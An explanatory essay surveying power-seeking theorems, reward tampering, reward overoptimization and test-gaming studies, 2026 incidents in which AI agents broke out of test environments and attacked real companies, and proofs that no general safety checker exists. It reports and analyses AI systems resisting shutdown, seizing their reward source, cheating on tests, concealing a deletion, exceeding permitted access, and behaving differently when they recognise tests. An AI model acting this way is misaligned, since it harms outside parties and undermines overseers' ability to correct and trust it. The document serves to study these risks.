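Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys, swords and other items. Suppose the reward depends only on the items held at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the items' values can't redirect it to another room. A better algorithm can reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the two values makes it fetch the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate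 that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful method can be applied to many tasks. In 2022 they could still explain the absence of danger by saying that agents were unable to learn such long sequences of actions, but that explanation becomes weaker as agents improve.

The same game can favour death instead of survival if one counts moves rather than final outcomes. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down the ladder. An agent that picks its first move by a reward attached to the move itself will do something else under four fifths of the reward assignments, even if climbing down is the only way to survive. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results are less worrying for agents that people can redirect only between moves, though such agents are less useful. They also say that the results do not prove that anyone will build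 an AI that seeks power over the world.

### Goals that fit the training

Most reward functions in an orbit are goals that no developer would reward and no training run would produce. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals that fit what the agent did in training. It assumes the agent has learned a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were the best ones. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, an agent ran past it to the end.

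Now suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and training never took it to the shutdown state or to any other state it can reach from here. Its behaviour in training then gives no evidence about the rewards of these states, so any rearrangement of those rewards still fits that behaviour. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward x only once. It can return repeatedly to some other state with reward y and collect yV in total, where V is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If the agent is patient enough, V is above 1. If shutdown is best, then x ≥ yV, so x is greater than y. After the two states swap rewards, shutdown gives y and the other state gives xV, which is more, so the agent continues. With n such states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with the training behaviour favour avoiding shutdown,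 or 90% when n is 9.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and it cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The ban on negative rewards matters because if the agent lost a point with every further step and shutdown ended the losses, it would shut down at once.

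The remaining assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. The result depends mostly on the random choice, which implies that what the agent learned in familiar states has no influence on what it values in unfamiliar ones. But neural networks are useful because they carry over what they have learned. The CoinRun agent carried over the wrong goal, but that goal had worked in training. Developers can also make one premise false by shutting the agent down during training and rewarding it for complying. The proof would then no longer apply, though the agent could still behave badly in other situations that training left out.

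### Agents that intervene in their own reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a more alarming conclusion without counting goals. Their agent has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

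The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward follows the number on the box and the hypothesis that it follows the number in front of the camera. As long as the two numbers agree, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. If the agent starts out 99% sure of the box hypothesis, it is still 99% sure after a million such observations. But the agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis.

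The test is worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives up one point of reward to run the test, and control of the camera would raise the reward to 1. If the camera hypothesis has a 1% chance of being right, the test has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 points for every later step. The total expected gain exceeds the one-point loss if the agent plans more than 250 steps ahead. An agent that plans ten steps ahead would not run the test.

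An agent that has run the test will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it competes with humanity for all available energy. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through the paper's six assumptions and the designs that might violate them.

| Step in the argument | Assumption behind it | What might break it |
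|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis | 1. It generates hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a human | An agent that never asks where its reward comes from |
| It takes the hypothesis seriously | 3. It has no large built-in bias against it | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| It decides rationally whether to test | 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning | A pessimistic agent, or a quantilizer |
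| The test is worth its price | 4. Testing is possible and costs little under either hypothesis | An agent that plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| It can take control of its reward | 5. A feat is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action, unless theory could rule it out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| People fail to stop it | 6. An advanced agent probably beats a weaker one wherever winning is possible | An agent that is not advanced enough |

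Several of these assumptions contain the word "likely" or "probably", so the conclusion is also probabilistic. If each of the six assumptions held independently with probability 0.9, all six would hold with probability 0.53. Cohen put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, but much of that estimate depends on guesses about which countries will pass laws and whether anyone will enforce them.

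The first assumption is the most sharply disputed. Turner has argued that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming what the network pursues. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward and then pursue it. This is a good reason to expect such agents to model the source of their reward, but a weaker reason to expect them to seize control of it, because a player can use the score to learn a game's rules without wanting to tamper with the score.

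*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) had earlier used causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains from tampering. An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but it may still feed the function false observations. Cohen objects that the proposed remedy for false observations requires designers to supply an accurate world model in advance, which nobody can do for the open world.

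### Objections to the counting

The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the power-seeking theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops the criticism at greater length and separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the theorems are mainly about the first.

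For that last step, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They acknowledge that there is not yet a formal account of when or why such policies disempower anyone. Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. The same theorems imply that a robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase straight away, because doing so would leave it with fewer possible futures.

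Another objection concerns what counts as one option. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If nine such states replace shutdown at the fork, there are twelve end states, and entering Dreamland is best in three quarters of the assignments. If this count reliably predicted behaviour, developers could make an agent safe by adding more states to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead value all the Dreamland states about equally, then it was also a mistake in the original example to treat each state as a separate, equally likely candidate for the best outcome.

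We can count only the features an agent cares about. In Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of Montezuma's Revenge, the reward depends only on the items held, so a thousand screens with the same items all have the same reward. Extra dreams would then make no difference. But this approach requires knowing which features a trained agent's goals refer to, and the theorem can't be used to identify them.

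Rewards are also not random draws, as Turner and colleagues point out, because designers try to specify good ones. Suppose the fork has N rooms, and training makes each assignment that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of the others. The probability that continuing is best is then N/(N + w). To bring this down to 1%, w has to be 297 with three rooms and 99 million with a million rooms. If training had to outweigh the alternatives one by one, it would have almost no chance of succeeding in a world with many options.

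Thorstad denies that training works like this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of these values would favour crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one. A person who has learned not to harm others has ruled out all these crimes at once, so w grows along with N. Whether AI systems learn in this way is an empirical question. Thorstad bases his optimism partly on a reply from GPT-4o, which refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task with real tools.

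In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random and works out what decision theory implies about its choices. Such an agent has some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires, but these biases can be slight. Suppose the agent can have outcome A for certain, have outcome B for certain, or toss a coin between C and D, and that each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss has the highest expected value 29% of the time, against about 35% for each certain outcome, because the average of two values is less often extreme. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options but doubts that disempowering people would preserve them, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

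Philosophers have also questioned individual steps in Bostrom's reasoning. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and finds the existing accounts inadequate.

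*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the most careful recent defence of instrumental convergence, makes weaker claims than Omohundro did. It formalises the thesis in three strengths and proves that no notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, if one choice opens up a career in medicine and another a career in law, which gives more power depends on what one wants to do, so the thesis makes no prediction. It is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because a position from which every outcome is reachable is at least as good as any other for nearly every goal, provided the agent gives up little to get there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies imperfect objectives instead, and gives formal conditions under which pursuing a fixed one tends to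 end in catastrophe once capabilities are sufficiently advanced.

### Applying the theorems to a real agent

Suppose the company tells its office agent that it will switch the agent off at six o'clock. The theorems give a reason to expect resistance if the agent compares long-run outcomes, is patient, has not learned from training to value compliance with shutdown, and is able to interfere. Under those conditions, only a small share of possible goals would make the agent indifferent to the off-switch, so indifference would be a coincidence. This supports Omohundro's claim in a weaker form, in which safe behaviour at the off-switch needs a specific cause, such as training on shutdown, a short planning horizon or a lack of means to resist. The theorems do not give a probability that this agent will resist, or a reason to think it would go on to take control of the company.

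Different people can check different premises. The company's engineers can find out whether the agent has permission to change the shutdown schedule or copy itself to another server. Only the developer knows whether training included shutdowns and how it rewarded the agent's response to them. Neither can tell with any confidence from the weights whether the network evaluates long-run outcomes or only repeats behavior that worked in training. But they can put the agent in a situation where resisting shutdown would be advantageous and watch what it does.

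## Experiments and incidents that test the theory

A test runs the actual network, so its result doesn't depend on a mathematical model of how the network works. A test can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Experiments on particular systems can show which policies training produces, which the theorems about proxies and power-seeking don't determine.

### How much optimisation a proxy can take

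Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually have people pick the better of two answers, then fit a second network to these choices. This reward model then scores the language model's answers as a proxy for human raters. Checking it against real people at every stage of training would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model's scores changed.

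They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score R, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

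The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the proxy misleading sooner. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers and the return to zero at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

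Bell-shaped noise unrelated to the gold score would only have slowed the score's rise, so its fall shows that the proxy's error was not just noise of that kind. Two other findings bear on the guarantees from limited optimisation. A penalty for KL divergence worked only like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. A language model with 6 billion weights reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy sooner. The comparison covered only two sizes, both tiny by 2026 standards.

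*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that use human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Then Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, their proxies had up to 4 billion, and their largest data set had 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to

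√min(log M, K).

This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues had derived it from a simplified model in which the true value of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They proved that, in this model, no method of using the comparisons can exceed a ceiling of this form. The fit on real networks showed that the simplified model was close enough, a check that researchers in this field can seldom make. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a proxy by collecting more data, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by a factor of about 1.4.

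In all these experiments, an AI model stood in for the people. They also measured the average quality of answers, and a drop in average quality is much less serious than a catastrophe.

### Whether models aim at the grader

A falling gold score doesn't show whether a model is a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker and an obedient model behave the same way as long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believes about its grader.

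Researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictitious memos, news articles and papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy's behavior shifts toward what the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader. An earlier version of the method, with only one authority in the documents, had failed because the models inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing. To check the new version, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

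They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% after reading documents saying that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87% case, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But its honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had read about the grader.

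The same trend appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did, while their preferences between users and the leadership changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

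This supports the premise of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that a capable agent will model the source of its reward, but not their conclusion that the agent will seize control of that source. The o3 results come from a single training run at one company, and vigji failed to reproduce a related effect in Olmo 3, which suggests that not every run has the same outcome. The method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

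### How often models cheat

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect reward can be hacked, but their theorem does not specify how often this happens. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The averages range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

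*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The other team's work is a small-scale example of the omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since the instruction mentioned only free space.

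All these developers train with imperfect rewards, yet the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the rate can also vary greatly within one company. A theorem that applies equally to every model can't explain such differences. The exact ranking is less reliable than the overall spread. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a measured rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low rate on ordinary tasks also doesn't establish how a model behaves on harder ones. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

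### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and called it a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes an agent that noted the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

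Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents, involving seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In every run, Claude was tasked with retrieving a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What happened | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
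| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed that the attack was allowed |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated outside accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real | It checked whether the internet was real but misread the evidence |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary view |

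Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that view in September, after its researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from various points in the record. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything.

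A company is judging its own product in this case, partly from written reasoning that may be incomplete. METR has begun an independent investigation. The finding about concealment also covers only these four incidents. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a separate British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that evaluation had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

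The agents gained access they had no right to, and Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for things it needed. This fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will gather resources as a means to other ends. But the power-seeking theorems about shutdown concern agents that keep their options open over the long run, and Anthropic describes nothing of that kind. One agent tried to abort its task. Another stopped on its own, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points.

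Recklessness explains more of what happened. Only obtaining the secret counted as success, the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the agents sacrificed the interests of outsiders, which were not part of the task. But the incidents don't refute the power-seeking theorems either. The agents were told to break into something, so their aggression is little evidence of what agents with other goals would do, and none of them needed to resist shutdown to succeed. A fair test of the theorems would use tasks that an agent can finish only if it stays switched on.

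The incidents also show how easily a correspondence assumption can fail. A proof that these tests were harmless could have been valid but not applied to the actual tests, because it assumed the agents were offline when they weren't. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the office agent handles 10,000 test inboxes without leaking a record. If every test has the same probability p of a leak, independently of the others, the chance of no leaks is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so 3 in 10,000 is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence. For n clean tests the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the agent handles a billion inboxes, the test result is still compatible with about 300,000 leaks. The true number could be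 zero, but showing with 95% confidence that the expected number is at most one would take about 3 billion clean tests.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when agents see each other's work. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, models that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A company that tested its agents one at a time would measure something like the lower figure, and could underestimate how often they would cheat when deployed as a team.

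It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. If each of the seven runs counts as one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about one chance in 7,000 of including any of them. The failure was rare because the situation that led to it seldom arose. When Anthropic recreated that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated and real, so its checks before release did not reveal the problem. In Gray Swan's public contests, testers deliberately looking for weaknesses got past models' safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts.

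Tests are also less reliable if a model can recognise them. Højmark and colleagues found a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only 100 of the 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate elsewhere rises from 0.03% to 3%. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that an agent could also behave well until a fixed date. No number of tests before that date would reveal this.

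Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. In Anthropic's recreation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in the real world than the 30% suggests. The same uncertainty applies to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It found more unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by two earlier OpenAI models, with the usual safeguards switched off and every action simulated.

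### Agents that are too capable to test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, partly because such agents may recognize when they are being tested. These agents are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. Suppose we want to test whether an agent that could escape human control would do so. If the test gives it a real opportunity, it may escape. If the opportunity is fake and the agent notices, it has every reason to behave well until the test is over. The test is not both safe and informative in either case. The paper also concludes that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build such agents.

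Testers could make the fake opportunity convincing, and Cohen accepted in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that this would work for a while. But at some level of capability an agent will recognize the deception, and years of successful results with weaker agents would then be irrelevant. This is a good objection to relying on deception forever, but it doesn't establish when the method stops working, and the tests are useful until then.

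Testers can also look for evidence that is harder for the agent to control. Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs through training instead of putting it in a staged scenario. Others examine the network's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about its grader even though it had written nothing about one. Such methods weaken the claim that a test is uninformative once the agent recognizes it, but nobody has shown that they would work on an agent able to escape control. Anthropic's analysis of what Mythos 5 really believed about its surroundings produced only weak evidence.

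The 2026 incidents accidentally tested agents that had real opportunities to cause harm. The incidents were informative, but they harmed outside companies. The damage was limited because these agents could not have permanently escaped control. Tests can be more or less safe, and the dilemma becomes severe only as the worst possible outcome becomes irreversible.

Even then, the dilemma shows only that a test could not uncover a dangerous tendency. The separate claim that the agent has such a tendency rests on theorems with disputed premises. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planning agents would in theory be harmless, even magnificent, but that nobody knows how to build or recognise them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* raises the same concern about tests but would base the rules on how autonomously an agent operates, which a regulator could observe more easily than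 its ability to escape. Another possibility is to examine the agent's program without running it, because the program is the same whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

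## Proofs that no general safety checker can exist

Reading a program's text can reveal what it would do in situations that no test has created. But this method has limits. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem.

Turing's argument starts by supposing that an algorithm, H, can determine whether any program halts on any given input. We can then use H to build a program G. Given the text of any program p, G uses H to determine whether p would halt with its own text as input. G loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. So when G is given its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that it will halt, and halts if H outputs that it won't. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

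### From halting to leaking

To turn this into a result about safety, take any program T and build an office agent that does two things in order:

1. It runs T in isolation, so that T can't send email.
2. If T stops, it emails a customer record to an outside address.

The agent leaks a record if and only if T halts. Suppose a safety checker gave the right verdict on every agent. Anyone could then find out whether T halts by pasting it into this template and giving the resulting agent to the checker. The checker would call the agent unsafe exactly when T halts, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a superintelligent checker, as long as it runs on a computer.

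*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that fits in a few lines of code. Let T go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's unproved conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The agent is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. A test of a million steps checked every even number up to about two million and found nothing wrong.

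The theorem shows that every checker fails to judge some agent correctly, but which agent that is depends on the checker. For any particular agent, either the checker that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right, though we may not know which. Random choices don't help. If a checker that tosses coins were right with probability at least 2/3 on every agent, a checker without coins could calculate its most likely answer and always be right, which the theorem rules out.

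The difficulty also lies only in confirming that an agent never leaks. Anyone who runs a leaky agent for long enough will see the leak, but no run, however long, can rule out a leak at the next step.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to all non-trivial properties of the functions programs compute, meaning properties that some computable functions have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has it.

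The proof works the same way. Suppose a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and choose a program q that has it. For any T, build a program that runs T first and then returns whatever q would return on the given input. If T halts, the new program computes the same function as q and so has the property. If T doesn't halt, the new program never returns anything and so lacks it. Any method for deciding the property could therefore be used to decide whether T halts. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

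Rice's theorem covers only input-output behaviour. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines or contains an instruction to send email, which a simple scan can check. Some safety arguments leave out this restriction. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That description is too broad, because it implies that no algorithm can count a program's instructions.

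### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligence as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. To contain R, a control system would have to compute Harm(R, D), which is true if running R on D harms humans, and block R whenever it is true. They assume that R's programming language includes an operation that harms humans. Substituting this operation for the leaked record gives their theorem that no single algorithm computes Harm correctly for every R and every D.

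To apply this theorem about all programs to the superintelligences in its title, the paper assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program. This assumption is not enough. A laptop with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but it cannot send email. The office's mail filter also works no matter how general the agent behind it is. An agent that runs every program it receives and gives it full access to the mail server is easy to judge too, because some input will certainly make it leak. The ability to simulate any program makes safety hard to decide only when the agent's actions in the world depend on the results of its simulations.

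A month after publication, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) made a related reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can reason about the particular program they are building and design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that such a system might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

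Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow applications such as train scheduling, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. This is a prediction about which designs will be useful. It may be right, but computability theory does not support it. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without a proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war.

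*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control anything simpler. But an impossibility proof for the hardest case does not carry over to simpler systems, and Yampolskiy agrees that a tic-tac-toe program can already be fully verified. He leaves the easy and average cases to future work, though those are the ones that matter to a developer who can choose what to build.

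### Rulebooks and Gödel's theorem

Pérez-Acle studies whether a gatekeeper that doesn't have to judge every program could still eventually approve every safe one. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper with unlimited time reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, though finding the certificate may take arbitrarily long.

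For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", a rulebook for certifying violations can be complete, because every violation can be certified by the number of steps after which it happens. But no sound rulebook has a certificate for every safe program. If one did, the gatekeeper could decide whether any program is safe by searching for both kinds of certificate in parallel, which would solve the halting problem.

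The stricter version of the office rule, which compares two runs with different records and requires that output not depend on a secret, is harder to check because neither rulebook can be complete. Suppose the agent immediately emails "received" to customers who are in debt, but runs T before sending the same email to anyone else. If T never halts, only customers in debt get the email, so receiving it reveals that a customer is in debt. But no finite observation can distinguish an agent that will never send the email from one that is slow to send it. Neither rulebook can be complete for the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer either, since there is always another customer to check, and an answer that hasn't come may still arrive.

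Pérez-Acle also proves that a rule about visible behaviour allows a certificate for every compliant program exactly when a finite record of events can show, once and for all, that a program has complied. One such rule is "publish a signed statement before doing anything else". A company that wants certificates should therefore require visible actions where it can. But the most important safety rules are prohibitions, and no finite record can show that a program will never break one.

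The missing certificates are closely related to a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. For safety, this means that in any sound proof system, some safe agents have no proof of safety.

We can construct such an agent from the rulebook. The agent searches for a certificate that approves its own code, and leaks a record if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the agent would find it and leak, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore contains no such certificate, so the search never ends and the agent never leaks. The agent is only a fixed number of bits longer than the program that checks certificates. Pérez-Acle built these agents for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each agent was about 940 characters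 longer than its checker.

The preceding argument proves that this agent is safe to anyone who trusts the rulebook. The gatekeeper could approve the agent by adding the rulebook's soundness as an assumption, but it would then be unable to approve another agent of the same kind. The practical loss is small because the agent only searches for a certificate.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every violation among the programs whose safety he could determine. But random programs are a poor model of code written by a capable AI, which might deliberately delay a violation until after a short test run. A sound rulebook would still work, because it rejects every unsafe program, including those written by an adversary.

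### The NIST proof about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof about guardrails, the filters and rules that stop an AI system from answering dangerous requests. According to the announcement, the proof implies that for any finite set of guardrails, there is always a prompt that gets past them. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by the NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), contains the proof and appeared in a security journal in May 2026.

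In Vassilev's model, a policy classes some prompts as unacceptable, and a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement about unacceptable prompts for which the checker accepts no proof. Vassilev follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin and uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". This is true of some unacceptable prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. For example, anyone can lengthen a request for bomb instructions by putting a remark about the weather in front of it.

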